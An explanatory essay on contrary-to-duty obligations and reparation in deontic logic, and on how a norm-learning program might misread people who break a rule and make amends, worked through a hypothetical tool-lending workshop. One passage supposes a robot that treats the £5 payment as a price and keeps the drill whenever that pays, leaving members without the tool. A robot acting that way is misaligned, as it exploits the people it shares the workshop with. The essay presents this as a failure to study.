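# Learning rules from people who break them and make amends: contrary-to-duty obligations and reparation

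## What does a learner see when someone breaks a rule and makes amends?

A contrary-to-duty obligation is a duty that someone acquires by failing to fulfil another duty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives the everyday examples of a person who should apologise for hurting a friend and a borrower who must pay a fine for overdue library books. Ideally, nobody would owe an apology or a fine, but most people neglect their duties now and then. What they do afterwards still matters, so morality and law include many rules about compensation, confession and apology.

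Logicians have worried about such duties since at least 1963, when Roderick Chisholm showed that the obvious way of writing them down leads to a contradiction. Lawmakers still use them. Under the European Union's AI Act, if a "notified body" (an organisation that checks whether AI systems conform to the Act) fails in its own duties, the authority that designated it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) treats this as a contrary-to-duty obligation. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of an artificial agent that ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, when the cabinet is not full, ought to place an order.

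The rules in the library example and the AI Act are written down. A program that must learn a place's rules by watching people has a harder task, because it sees the breach and the amends together, with neither labelled. For example, it might see a woman keep a drill overnight and leave £5 in a box. She may have broken a rule and made amends, but she may also have had a good excuse, rented the drill, or forgotten to return it and felt bad.

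### Obligations, violations and repairs

Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with duty and permission, usually takes obligation as its basic notion and defines the others from it. Write O(p) for "it is obligatory that p" and ¬ for "not". In the scheme that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out:

- p is forbidden (there is a prohibition on p) when O(¬p);
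- p is permissible (there is a permission for p) when ¬O(¬p), that is, when there is no obligation to avoid it;
- p is optional when neither O(p) nor O(¬p) holds.

A permissible act is optional only if a person may also leave it undone, so obligatory acts are permissible but not optional. If returning a drill is optional, keeping it breaks no rule.

A violation occurs when p is obligatory and p does not happen. Obligation differs from necessity in this respect, because anything necessary is true but many obligatory things are never done. Governatori and Rotolo (2006) argue in *Logic of Violations* that a norm nobody could violate would be useless. For example, an obligation "to kill or not to kill" gives no one a reason to do anything.

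The names for the two layers of duty, primary and secondary obligations, come from Prakken and Sergot's *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*. The primary obligation is the rule that applies before anything has gone wrong. The secondary, or contrary-to-duty, obligation is what a person must do once they have broken the primary one. A repair is an act, such as a payment, restitution or an apology, that someone does to make up for a breach.

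Some contrary-to-duty obligations don't require any repair, although Governatori and Rotolo describe the common reading as treating them all as duties to repair. Prakken and Sergot imagine regulations for a holiday cottage which state that there must be no fence, and that if there is a fence, it must be white. Painting the fence white makes the breach less bad but compensates nobody, and the owner still has to pay any fine for having a fence at all. Another example, which they take from the philosopher James Forrester, is the rule that one must not kill, but that anyone who does kill should kill gently. In the AI Act example, the secondary duty falls on a different party from the one that failed.

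The primary obligation still applies whether or not a secondary one repairs anything because, as Prakken and Sergot put it, violating an obligation does not make it inapplicable to the situation. International law has the same principle. According to the commentary in the United Nations' *Article 29. Continued duty of performance*, a state that has stopped its wrongful conduct and made full reparation still has to perform the obligation it breached. The injured state may sometimes end a treaty over a serious breach, but the state at fault cannot release itself from the obligation by making reparation.

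### Learning rules by watching

A norm learner is a program that infers obligations, prohibitions and permissions from the behaviour it observes. It learns from traces, which are recorded sequences of states and actions, each from one observed episode. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) describes a program that works out what goal the agent was pursuing in a trace, then generates the other plans that would have reached the same goal. It treats steps that appear in every trace with that goal as candidate obligations, and steps the agent could have taken but avoided as candidate prohibitions.

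The basic version assumes that everyone complies, so a single violation permanently removes a real obligation from the list of candidates. Oren and Meneguzzi therefore add a second version, which counts the evidence for and against each candidate and keeps those whose ratio exceeds a threshold. This version can handle occasional violations, but not what comes after them. They acknowledge that their norms cannot express contrary-to-duty obligations, and give an obligation to pay reparations as an example.

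Other learners rely on an assumption about the community. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) propose a newcomer that starts by believing that most people around it comply with a shared set of norms while pursuing their own goals. It uses both compliance and violation as evidence of what those norms are.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can learn a hidden, deliberately arbitrary norm in a simulated community, such as a café. The model is a newcomer with 200 steps to work out the norm, and anyone who breaks it gets a red X that everyone can see. In the test episodes that followed, Claude Opus 5 did best, completing its tasks without a violation 55.3% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 44.0%, but 90.7% when it was told the norm, so most of its failures came from not working it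 out.

More worryingly for present purposes, the models' beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after they saw others violate the norm, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol falsely believed it had to keep its distance from members of another group. Other agents made 173 moves that contradicted this belief without being penalised, but the model revised it only after incurring a penalty itself. But a newcomer to any orderly place mostly sees other people complying, and the breaches it sees are other people's too.

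A second difficulty is telling the rule apart from everything else people happen to do. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, had language models debate exam questions in a group that shared its reasoning with a newcomer only if the newcomer's messages followed a hidden norm. When the group also had quirks that nobody enforced, the newcomers copied the quirks along with the norm, even when the copying carried an explicit penalty. A program like this could watch someone keep a drill and pay £5, then reproduce the whole sequence without knowing which part was wrong.

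### The workshop log

The invented example used below is a shared workshop that lends out a tool each day. Its members would tell a visitor that tools must be back on the rack by closing time, and that people who keep one overnight usually put £5 in a box. This doesn't settle whether the £5 makes amends for breaking a rule or is a fee for keeping the tool longer, since people also say a car "must" be out of a car park by a certain time when they could pay for another hour. The norm learner has only the log of 100 evenings, with one trace for each.

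| | Urgent job under way | No urgent job | All evenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool returned | 12 | 78 | 90 |
| Tool kept | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

On 9 of the 10 evenings when a borrower kept the tool, the borrower paid the £5. On 6 of the 10, other people reproached the borrower. Borrowers kept the tool on 40% of the evenings with an urgent job and on 2.5% of the other evenings.

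A repaired breach is a trace in which someone breaks a rule and a repair follows. The nine evenings with a payment look like repaired breaches. The name is convenient, but using it assumes that there was a breach and that the £5 was meant to repair it, and the learner has to justify both assumptions.

### Four readings of the same evenings

There are four rival explanations of what happened on those evenings. Stated as rules about this workshop, they are:

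- Secondary obligation: tools must be back on the rack by closing time, and anyone who keeps one must put £5 in the box to make up for it.
- Exception: tools must be back by closing time unless an urgent job is under way, in which case keeping one violates nothing.
- Price: a borrower may return the tool by closing time or keep it overnight for £5, and the two are equally acceptable.
- Error: tools must be back by closing time, and the evenings when one was not back came from slips, ignorance, inability or faulty recording, which reveal nothing about what the rule allows.

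The totals don't rule out any of these readings, but the reproaches are hard to explain if the payments are a price, and an exception to the rule wouldn't normally call for payment. Different readings could also apply to different evenings. Perhaps the eight urgent evenings were exceptions and the other two were lapses of memory.

Suppose the workshop gets a robot that borrows the drill for its own jobs and acts on whichever reading it has learned.

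Under the secondary-obligation reading, the robot plans to return the drill every evening. If it fails, for example because its battery dies across the room from the rack, it puts £5 in the box and goes back to returning the drill the next day. Governatori and Rotolo allow that someone under a norm can see this as a choice between doing what the norm requires and taking the sanction, but they add that the two options are not on the same level. The robot aims to return the drill and pays only when it has failed to do so.

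The price reading leads to the same £5 payment whenever the drill stays out overnight, but it differs in how often the drill stays out. Suppose that on 30 of the next 100 evenings, having the drill overnight is worth £8 to the robot. With the price reading, it keeps the drill on all 30, puts £150 in the box and comes out £90 ahead. The other members find an empty hook on 30 mornings, compared with 10 for the whole workshop in the log. If they thought of the £5 as amends, they will feel that the robot is exploiting them. The robot has no reason to stop, because on its reading it has never done anything wrong.

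People do sometimes weigh the penalty against the benefit when deciding whether to break a rule. Bench-Capon and Modgil argue in *Rules are Made to be Broken* that artificial agents also need to be able to violate norms when the situation calls for it, sometimes judging the sanction worth accepting. Oren and Meneguzzi likewise note that a rational agent may break a norm when the benefit outweighs the penalty. In both cases, the norm still applies to the agent who breaks it. Some of the ten keepers may have made this calculation on a busy evening and known they were in the wrong. A learner that mistakes the calculation for the rule fails to learn that breaking the rule is wrong.

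With the error reading, the robot aims to return the drill every evening, as it would with the secondary-obligation reading. But the first time it fails, it has not learned what to do next, because it discarded the ten evenings that could have taught it, along with their nine payments, as noise. It might bring the drill back in the morning without a word, or leave it wherever the battery died. It will pay only by chance.

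The exception reading goes wrong in a less obvious way. The robot keeps the drill whenever an urgent job is on and having it is useful, and it makes no amends because it sees nothing to make up for. But people in the log returned the tool on 12 of the 20 urgent evenings, and they objected when others did not. Only two of the kept evenings fell outside urgent jobs, so at least four of the six reproaches must have come on urgent evenings, when the robot treats keeping the drill as allowed. On a quiet evening it does recognise a breach but, like the robot with the error reading, it doesn't know what amends to make.

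A learner can also mistake a price for a secondary obligation, which does less harm in this workshop. If the £5 is really a rental charge, a robot that mistakes it for amends will return the drill to the rack on 30 evenings when nobody would have minded if it stayed out. The robot forgoes the £90, and the box does not receive its £150.

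## Why does an ordinary if-then rule fail to capture the duty to make amends?

Logicians who tried to write a duty to make amends as an if-then rule, alongside the duty it depends on, got either a contradiction or a rule that added nothing. This is a problem for a norm learner that settles on the secondary-obligation reading, because it has to store that reading in some format, and the natural choice seems to be an if-then rule such as "if the tool is not back by closing time, the borrower ought to pay £5".

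### Jones and his neighbours

Chisholm's 1963 example concerns a man, Jones, whose neighbours need help. McNamara and Prakken's *Introduction* to a collection on deontic logic and computer science gives it in four sentences. Here g stands for "Jones goes to help his neighbours" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming".

- It ought to be that Jones goes: O(g).
- It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming: O(g → t).
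- If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming: ¬g → O(¬t).
- He does not go: ¬g.

The rule against telling them is the contrary-to-duty obligation, since it applies only if Jones fails to go. All four sentences could be true together, and none of them seems to follow from the others. A good translation into logic should preserve both features.

Standard deontic logic, the system in which people first tried this, grew out of a 1951 paper by Georg Henrik von Wright. Its usual interpretation relies on possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might go. Some of these worlds are ideal, meaning that everything in them goes as it should, and O(p) is true when p holds in every ideal world. Chisholm's puzzle and its relatives need only three principles:

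- If O(p → q) and O(p), then O(q).
- O(p) and O(¬p) are never both true.
- Whatever follows logically from something obligatory is itself obligatory.

The arrow is the material conditional of elementary logic, which is false only when the part before the arrow is true and the part after it is false. So "if p, then q" is true whenever p is false, whether or not q is true.

The contradiction takes three steps:

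1. O(g) and O(g → t) give O(t), so Jones ought to tell his neighbours he is coming.
2. ¬g and ¬g → O(¬t) give O(¬t), so he ought not to tell them.
3. O(t) and O(¬t) cannot both be true.

Few people solve the problem by giving up the principle that obligations never conflict, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons. First, Jones doesn't seem to face a dilemma. He should have gone, and since he isn't going, he shouldn't say that he is. Second, in this family of logics a single conflict makes everything obligatory, because O(t) and O(¬t) combine into an obligation to do something contradictory, and anything follows from a contradiction.

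Even without the conflict, O(g) and O(¬t) combine into O(g ∧ ¬t), which means that Jones ought to go and not tell them he is coming. Prakken and Sergot call this kind of result the "pragmatic oddity". In the encyclopedia's version, a person who has broken a promise ought both to keep it and to apologise for not keeping it.

### Moving the "ought"

The two conditional rules differ in how much the "ought" covers. In O(g → t) it covers the whole conditional, while in ¬g → O(¬t) it covers only the part after the arrow. Loewer and Belzer (1983), in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, go through the other combinations, including those that give both rules the same form, and find that each makes at least one sentence redundant.

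Suppose the "ought" covers the whole conditional in both rules, so that the contrary-to-duty rule becomes O(¬g → ¬t). Jones goes in every ideal world, because O(g) is true. In those worlds ¬g is false, so ¬g → ¬t is true whether or not t is. The contrary-to-duty rule therefore follows from O(g) alone.

Now suppose the "ought" covers only the second part of both rules, so that the rule about telling becomes g → O(t). Jones doesn't go, so this conditional is again automatically true, because it follows from ¬g. The remaining combination, g → O(t) with O(¬g → ¬t), has both faults.

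This is a problem because the reasoning that derives O(¬g → ¬t) from O(g) works whatever comes after the arrow, so it also derives O(¬g → t). The duty to go would then imply a rule that if Jones stays at home, he tells his neighbours he is coming, and another that if he stays at home, he steals their car.

### A rule that a learner has no reason to add

These logicians were not writing about machine learning, so the next step is an inference from their result. In the workshop, let r stand for "the borrower returns the tool by closing time" and p for "the borrower puts £5 in the box". The primary obligation is O(r). One way to write the secondary obligation is O(¬r → p), meaning that it ought to be that whoever keeps the tool past closing time pays. In standard deontic logic, O(r) already implies O(¬r → p).

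Many learners prefer short rule sets, since a long enough list of rules can fit any log. Suppose a learner initially treats O(r) alone as eight times as likely as O(r) together with O(¬r → p), and judges each set by what follows from it. Because O(¬r → p) already follows from O(r), the two sets have the same consequences, and each evening in the log is as probable under one set as under the other. The odds therefore stay at eight to one after 100 evenings or 100,000, and the nine payments don't change them. The payments wouldn't change the odds even if the workshop forbade late borrowers to pay, because O(¬r → ¬p) also follows from O(r).

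A learner could instead use ¬r → O(p), which yields an obligation to pay on each of the ten late evenings. But combined with O(r), it also yields O(r ∧ p), so the ideal late evening is one on which the borrower returns the drill and pays for having kept it. If the members also think that someone who returns a tool on time shouldn't pay, or O(r → ¬p), then every late evening produces Jones's contradiction. A learner that has to stay consistent could keep all three rules only by throwing out as bad data the ten late evenings it needs to learn from.

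Many programmers would naturally have the learner count how many of its listed rules are broken each evening. With O(r) and O(¬r → p) on the list, returning the tool breaks neither rule, keeping it and paying breaks one, and keeping it without paying breaks both. The second rule, which seemed redundant, now distinguishes paying from not paying. But the learner is now ranking evenings instead of simply classifying them as ideal or not ideal.

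### Ranking the outcomes

Prakken and Sergot trace the fault of standard deontic logic to its having only two grades of world, ideal and non-ideal. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets*, by Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues (2020), illustrates this with an imaginary town that forbids dogs but requires anyone who has a dog to have a fence. Having a dog and a fence is better than having a dog without a fence, but worse than having no dog. Under the two-grade scheme, both cases with a dog are non-ideal, so neither can be ranked above the other.

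The remedy is a two-place, or "dyadic", obligation O(B|A), which means that B ought to hold given A. Von Wright introduced the notation in 1956, and Bengt Hansson and David Lewis later interpreted it by ranking situations from better to worse. On their account, O(B|A) is true when B holds in the best situations where A holds. More exactly, some situation with both A and B must rank above every situation with A but without B. An unconditional obligation O(B) is the special case in which A rules nothing out, so B must hold in the best situations overall.

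For the workshop, the secondary-obligation reading gives this ranking:

| Rank | Outcome | Evenings in the log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Returned | 90 |
| 2 | Kept and paid | 9 |
| 3 | Kept and unpaid | 1 |

O(r) is true because the evenings when the tool is returned rank highest. O(p|¬r) is true because, among the evenings when it isn't returned, those with a payment rank highest. The evenings with a returned tool can no longer make the payment rule true by default. If ranks 2 and 3 swapped places, O(r) would still hold but O(p|¬r) would not, so the secondary obligation is now a separate claim about the workshop.

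The learner that began with odds of eight to one against including the payment rule might assume that people who have kept a tool choose the better of the two remaining outcomes 90% of the time, and choose evenly if neither is better. Nine payments and one non-payment are then about 40 times as probable if paying ranks above not paying as they are if the two tie. This moves the odds to about five to one in favour of the payment rule. But people would make the same nine payments if they were just paying a fee to keep the tool, so the calculation doesn't show whether paying ranks second to returning the tool or ties with it for first place.

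Inferring a ranking from a log depends heavily on the assumption about how people choose. Loewer and Belzer argue more generally that even someone who knew all the facts of the actual history, and what ought to be done at every moment of it, usually could not recover a unique ranking. Many rankings would typically fit, and choosing between them requires knowing what people ought to have done in situations that never arose. A norm learner has even less information, since it observes only what people did.

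A learner doesn't have to list the whole ranking. Calegari and colleagues use CP-nets, a format from AI research that stores preferences as comparisons between outcomes that differ in one respect. Three comparisons are enough for the workshop: returning is better than keeping, whether or not the borrower pays; after keeping, paying is better than not paying; and after returning, not paying is better. Together they fix the order of all four combinations, with returning the tool and paying anyway in second place. Each comparison concerns a single choice, so it is easier to check against a log than the whole ranking.

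### Getting from the rule to the payment

A conditional obligation is of little use to a robot until it leads to an instruction. Suppose closing time has passed and the robot still has the drill. It knows that ¬r is true and it has learned O(p|¬r). Concluding that it ought to pay is "factual detachment":

- From A and O(B|A), infer O(B).

The corresponding inference from what ought to happen, and not from what did, is "deontic detachment":

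- From O(A) and O(B|A), infer O(B).

People use deontic detachment when they plan. Jones ought to go, and given that he goes, he ought to tell his neighbours, so he ought to tell them.

Using both inferences together brings back Chisholm's contradiction, though each looks harmless alone. O(g) and O(t|g) give O(t) by deontic detachment, while ¬g and O(¬t|¬g) give O(¬t) by factual detachment. Loewer and Belzer conclude that no consistent extension of standard deontic logic can contain both. In the workshop, the robot would have a duty not to pay, because it ought to have returned the drill and people who return tools don't pay, and also a duty to pay, because it didn't return it.

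The Hansson–Lewis ranking keeps deontic detachment and gives up factual detachment. An unconditional obligation depends on the best outcomes overall, and those stay the same even when the drill is out after hours. The robot would know that paying is best given that it has kept the drill, but it couldn't conclude that it ought to pay. The logician Job van Eck described this as a dilemma, as the Internet Encyclopedia reports. It is hard to take a conditional obligation seriously if it can never become unconditional. But if it always becomes unconditional when its condition is true, two compatible rules can produce conflicting obligations.

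Peter Mott's *On Chisholm's paradox* (1973) discusses a different approach, which keeps the one-place "ought" and replaces the material conditional with a stronger "if". Mott concludes from Chisholm's paradox that our duties depend on the best world we can reach from here, not on what happens in a perfect one. A common version of this approach uses the counterfactual "if", as in "if Jones were not to go, he ought not to tell them". This allows factual detachment and blocks deontic detachment. Critics object that it detaches duties too early, because a borrower who will in fact keep the drill tonight would already have, at noon, a duty to pay as well as a duty to return it. The pragmatic oddity also survives, since the duty to return the drill remains and can be combined with the duty to pay.

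### What time solves

One answer to the objection about noon is to apply the duty that follows from a breach only once the breach is settled, meaning that nobody can prevent it any longer. Loewer and Belzer build a system on this idea. In their version of Chisholm's story, Arabella ought to buy a train ticket to visit her grandmother, ought to call ahead if she buys it, and ought not to call if she doesn't. She ought to buy the ticket and call while she still can buy it, but once it is too late to buy one, she ought not to call. The two duties about calling hold at different times, so they don't contradict each other.

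This approach ranks whole histories, and the duty at every moment is to bring about one of the best histories still available. It suits the workshop log well. Until closing time, the robot's duty is to return the drill, because it does so in the best available history. After closing time, that history is no longer available, and in the best remaining one the robot puts £5 in the box, so that becomes its duty. The robot can use both kinds of detachment as long as it keeps track of the time.

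Loewer and Belzer add a second condition: the known facts must include everything relevant. Their example is Riggs, who murdered his grandfather and then claimed the inheritance that a valid will had left him. The will was a reason for him to inherit, but the court refused because nobody should profit from their own wrong. A robot that detaches a duty as soon as one condition holds could miss a relevant fact like the murder.

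In this system, once something is settled, it counts as what ought to be, so after closing time it is formally true that the drill ought to be out. Loewer and Belzer deal with this problem by adding a backward-looking "ought", which evaluates a past act by the options that were open at an earlier time. A robot would also need this second "ought", because otherwise it would pay its £5 with no record of having failed at anything.

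Parent and van der Torre (2017), in *Detachment in Normative Systems*, require any logic of norms to treat a broken obligation as still in force. The ranking alone can't express a duty to return the tool given that it stays out, because even the best evenings on which it stays out are evenings on which it isn't returned. A learner can still record the breach by comparing O(r), the duty to return the tool, with the fact that r is false.

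The appeal to time doesn't work for Chisholm's own story. As McNamara and Prakken point out, Jones has to tell his neighbours he is coming before he goes. If he has only decided to stay at home, he can still change his mind, so when he must choose what to tell them, it isn't yet settled whether he will go.

José Carmo and Andrew Jones therefore proposed that a person's decisions can also settle matters. The Internet Encyclopedia objects that this makes duties too easy to escape, because someone could get rid of an obligation by deciding not to meet it. In the workshop, a borrower who decided at noon to keep the drill would from then on have a duty to pay instead of a duty to return it, so she could almost buy her way out of returning it.

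### Murders and fences

Forrester's 1984 gentle-murder case is harder for temporal accounts. Smith ought not to kill his mother, but if he does, he ought to kill her gently. He does kill her, so he ought to kill her gently. Killing her gently entails killing her, so the principle that whatever an obligatory act entails is also obligatory implies that he ought to kill her.

The two duties can't be assigned to different times, because the killing and its gentleness happen together. One could drop the principle about consequences, but Prakken and Sergot reply that some form of it has to stay, because someone told not to kill must be able to work out that they ought not to kill by strangling. Another suggestion, inspired by Hector-Neri Castañeda, is that only the gentleness is obligatory and the killing is just the circumstance in which that duty arises.

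Castañeda's approach rests on a distinction between the acts people ought to do and the states of affairs in which they ought to do them. The white-fence rule in Prakken and Sergot's holiday cottage example is hard to fit into this distinction, because having a fence and having a white fence are both states of affairs. It is also hard for temporal accounts to handle, because the fence exists and is white at the same time.

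The Internet Encyclopedia describes a similar case in which there must be no dog and no warning sign, but if there is a dog, there must be a sign. The dog is already there, so its presence is settled, and factual detachment gives a duty to have a sign. Deontic detachment gives a duty not to have one at the same moment, which makes the temporal system inconsistent.

A norm learner in the workshop could easily come across a rule of this type, such as one that requires anyone who keeps a drill overnight to keep it indoors. The borrower follows this rule during the same hours that they are wrongly keeping the drill, so we can't separate the two duties by having the second begin after the breach.

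The ranking handles all of these cases if the learner keeps each secondary duty attached to its condition. Not killing ranks above killing gently, which ranks above killing in any other way. Having no fence ranks above having a white fence, which ranks above having a fence of another colour. Prakken and Sergot read "given that he kills" as a context that the person takes for granted when deciding what to do. The moral code can still forbid the killing while ranking the ways of doing it.

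However, a ranking doesn't determine which other duties still apply after someone breaks one. If borrowers ought to clean their tools, someone who keeps a drill overnight presumably ought to clean it too. But in the ranking, the duty to clean tools only means that the tools are clean on the very best evenings. It doesn't restrict how the evenings when the drill is kept rank against one another.

Parent and van der Torre use Forrester's case to show why a learner can't assume that every duty carries over to situations where one has been broken. Smith ought not to kill, so he ought not to kill gently. If that second duty still holds when he kills, it contradicts his duty to kill gently if he kills at all. Prakken and Sergot answer that the best situations after a breach should resemble the ideal ones as closely as the breach allows, but they find that the standard ranking needs extra machinery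 to guarantee this. Without it, the learner would have to learn the cleaning rule again for late returns, by seeing enough drills come back both late and dirty and enough people complain about them.

In the ranking, a white fence and a £5 payment are also both simply second best, although only the payment could be meant to make up for the breach. Governatori and Rotolo's ⊗ operator is designed to record that difference.

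## What does a reparation chain say about someone who breaks the rule and pays?

A reparation chain is an ordered rule, written A ⊗ B, that means "do A, and if you violate A, do B to make up for it". Governatori and Rotolo introduced the ⊗ operator so that a single rule could state both a duty and the amends for breaking it. In the workshop example, the secondary-obligation reading is r ⊗ p, where r is returning the tool by closing time and p is putting £5 in the box. Under this chain, a borrower who keeps a drill overnight and pays has broken a rule and repaired the breach. But a learner can easily miss that the borrower broke a rule, depending on what it stores and what it derives from the chain.

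### Reading a chain

A chain can have any number of links. Suppose anyone who keeps a tool and doesn't pay must also sweep the workshop floor on Saturday (w). The rule becomes r ⊗ p ⊗ w. The borrower must return the tool. If they don't, they must pay, which makes up for keeping it. If they don't pay either, they must sweep, which makes up for not paying. When a rule applies only under some condition, the condition is written before a double arrow, so ¬r ⇒ p means that paying is obligatory if the tool isn't returned. The double arrow marks a rule and is not the material conditional →.

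The order of the links matters. Under the chain p ⊗ r, everybody would owe £5 a night and could make up for not paying by returning a tool, which would be a strange rule. Repeating a link adds nothing, so r ⊗ p ⊗ r is equivalent to r ⊗ p, because the second r applies only after the borrower has already failed to do r.

In their 2006 logic, Governatori and Rotolo treat r ⊗ ¬r as equivalent to ⊤, a formula that is always true. Under r ⊗ ¬r, not returning the tool would make up for not returning it, so every breach would be repaired. They treat r ⊗ ⊤, where anything makes up for keeping the tool, the same way. A rule that requires nothing further to repair a breach therefore imposes no duty in this logic.

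### Merging separate rules

A learner may well find the duty and the amends at different times and list them as two rules. The 2006 logic has an introduction rule that combines them, which in its simplest form is:

- From ⇒ A and ¬A ⇒ B, infer ⇒ A ⊗ B.

In the workshop example, the rules ⇒ r and ¬r ⇒ p combine into the chain ⇒ r ⊗ p. The chain keeps any other conditions from the original rules, so if only people who borrow power tools owe the £5, it covers only power tools.

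The chain now contains everything in the two original rules, so the learner can discard them. In Governatori and Rotolo's term, the chain subsumes the rules. A chain also subsumes any shorter chain that it begins with, so r ⊗ p ⊗ w makes r ⊗ p redundant. But the learner has to finish merging before it discards anything, because a rule that looks redundant beside one chain may still be needed to build another.

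One breach can require several repairs. The chain r ⊗ p doesn't require anyone to return the drill after closing time, because r covers only returns before then. If the workshop also has the rule ¬r ⇒ m, where m stands for returning the drill the next morning, merging produces r ⊗ m alongside r ⊗ p, and a late borrower must do both p and m.

Contradictory repairs cancel each other out. If one rule requires late borrowers to pay and another forbids it, the logic reduces the pair to plain r, a duty with no recognised repair. This improves on standard deontic logic, in which the duty to return the tool implies both rules.

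But the introduction rule merges too much, because it turns every duty that depends on a breach into a reparation for that breach. In the chain it builds from the holiday-cottage regulations, white paint makes up for having a fence. In Governatori and Rotolo's own treatment of Forrester's gentle murder, killing gently is the reparation for killing. The notation can separate a £5 payment that makes up for a breach from a coat of white paint that doesn't, but chains built with this rule treat both as reparations.

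### Ideal, sub-ideal and non-ideal evenings

Governatori and Rotolo grade each situation against each rule. If the rule applies, the situation is:

- ideal if the first link holds;
- sub-ideal if the first link fails but a later one holds, with every link before it violated;
- non-ideal if every link fails.

A situation is non-ideal overall if it is non-ideal for at least one rule. It is sub-ideal if it is sub-ideal for at least one rule and non-ideal for none, and ideal only if it is ideal for every rule.

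The grades depend on whether the learner has merged its rules:

| Outcome | Evenings in the log | With ⇒ r and ¬r ⇒ p kept separate | With r ⊗ p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned | 90 | Ideal | Ideal |
| Kept and paid | 9 | Non-ideal | Sub-ideal |
| Kept and unpaid | 1 | Non-ideal | Non-ideal |

Before the rules are merged, the nine borrowers who paid have violated ⇒ r, which includes no reparation, so they rank no better than the one who didn't pay. Governatori and Rotolo reject that result and grade situations only after merging. Payment then raises an evening from non-ideal to sub-ideal but can't make it ideal.

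Grading rule by rule also helps answer whether a borrower who keeps a drill overnight still has to clean it, which the ranking of outcomes left open. Here the cleaning rule is separate and has no condition about lateness, so it applies on late evenings too. Someone who keeps a drill overnight, pays £5 and brings it back filthy is sub-ideal for r ⊗ p but non-ideal for the cleaning rule, and therefore non-ideal overall.

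Chisholm's story about Jones also produces no conflicting duties. "Jones goes" and "if he doesn't go, he doesn't tell them" merge into g ⊗ ¬t, while "if he goes, he tells them" stays as g ⇒ t. When Jones stays at home, g ⇒ t doesn't apply, so no rule requires him to tell them. Staying at home without telling them is sub-ideal, and staying at home after telling them is non-ideal, so he ought not to tell them.

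Some of these puzzles don't arise in the logic because it can't express them. Its rules can't contain "and" or "or", and Governatori and Rotolo acknowledge that it can't represent the fact that killing gently implies killing. It therefore can't derive a ban on killing by strangling from a ban on killing, a step that Prakken and Sergot insist on.

### "Return the tool or pay"

Governatori and Rotolo approximate the meaning of a chain in ordinary logic. For the workshop, the approximation is r ∨ (¬r → p), "the borrower returns the tool, or if not, pays". This formula is false only when the borrower neither returns the tool nor pays, so it is equivalent to r ∨ p, "the borrower returns the tool or pays". They acknowledge this equivalence and say that the chain differs in the order of its links, which ranks returning the tool above paying.

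The plain disjunction can't represent that preference. It is true on 99 of the 100 evenings, and would be true on the same 99 if the workshop's rule were the reversed chain p ⊗ r or if the £5 were simply a price.

Something similar happens when we use the logic to work out what a person ought to do. Governatori and Rotolo take the facts so far and look for the smallest completions that are at least sub-ideal. After closing time, with the drill still out, the only such completion is to pay, which is correct. At noon, when nothing has happened yet, there are two, {r} (returning the drill) and {¬r, p} (keeping it and paying). To select {r}, the learner must also compare the two and keep the ideal one.

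That step isn't always possible. In one example, a boy named John eats a cake meant for guests, and his mother tells him to buy another or apologise. The logic has no "or", so it represents her instruction as two chains that list the repairs in opposite orders. As a result, neither repair is more ideal than the other. This is harmless in John's case because his mother doesn't mind which he does.

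Suppose the workshop's members label each evening acceptable or unacceptable, and the learner skips the comparison and stores only what it needs to reproduce the labels. It would store r ∨ p. When its robot plans the day at noon, the robot has two acceptable plans and no reason to prefer returning the drill, so it behaves like the robot that learned the price reading. Its record would show no breaches, however often it kept the drill and paid.

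Recording one more number per evening would prevent this. It would be 1 if the borrower satisfied the first link of the chain, 2 if they reached the second, and so on. Governatori and Rotolo suggest adapting a similar "degree of violation" from a logic of ordered disjunctions by Brewka, Benferhat and Le Berre, but leave the details to future work. The number would also distinguish paying from sweeping the floor, which are both graded "sub-ideal".

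Alternatively, a learner could store two sets of outcomes, A and B. *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (2026) studies models of a basic pair of duties, one of which applies when the other has failed. One of these models fits the workshop well if A contains the outcomes in which the tool comes back and B contains those in which it comes back or the borrower pays. If some outcomes in A are still possible, whatever holds in all of them is obligatory. If none are, the same test applies to B, and if no outcome in B is possible either, nothing is obligatory. B alone is the plain disjunction, and adding A restores the order between returning the tool and paying. However, this definition doesn't distinguish making amends from merely doing the next best thing.

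### Why the payment doesn't permit the breach

Governatori and Rotolo's 2006 article ends by sketching some tentative rules for permission. From r ⊗ p they would infer that returning the tool is permissible and that paying is permissible if the tool isn't returned. They give no rule that makes keeping the tool permissible. This seems right, but the usual way of interpreting permission leads to a different answer.

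*Sequence Semantics for Norms and Obligations* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2016) explains the problem with the usual possible-worlds account, in which an act is permissible if it happens in at least one acceptable world. An evening when the borrower keeps the drill and pays is legally acceptable, because the payment compensates for the breach. On this account, keeping the drill is therefore permissible. But the chain makes returning the drill obligatory, and without that obligation there would be nothing to compensate for.

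Their answer is to stop reading obligations off the list of acceptable worlds. Each world in their models has two separate stores. One holds norms, as sequences, and the other holds obligations. Write ‖r‖ for the set of worlds in which r is true. Then r ⊗ p is true in a world if the sequence ⟨‖r‖, ‖p‖⟩ is in its store of norms, and O(r) is true if ‖r‖ is in its store of obligations. Two conditions, which can be added to the basic system as axioms, connect the stores:

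- If a sequence is in the store of norms, its first member is in the store of obligations.
- If the first k members of the sequence are all false in that world, member k + 1 is in the store of obligations too.

On an evening when the borrower keeps the drill and pays, these conditions yield both O(r) and O(p). The borrower has violated O(r) and fulfilled O(p). Paying doesn't make it permissible to keep the drill, because O(r) still holds. A learner using this format could recognise the evening as compliant with the chain and still count a breach.

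It would have to store the chain as a single linked rule. Governatori and colleagues compare the chain with two separate norms, one requiring r and the other requiring p. Under the separate norms, the borrower would owe £5 even after returning the drill on time, and paying would not make up for keeping the drill.

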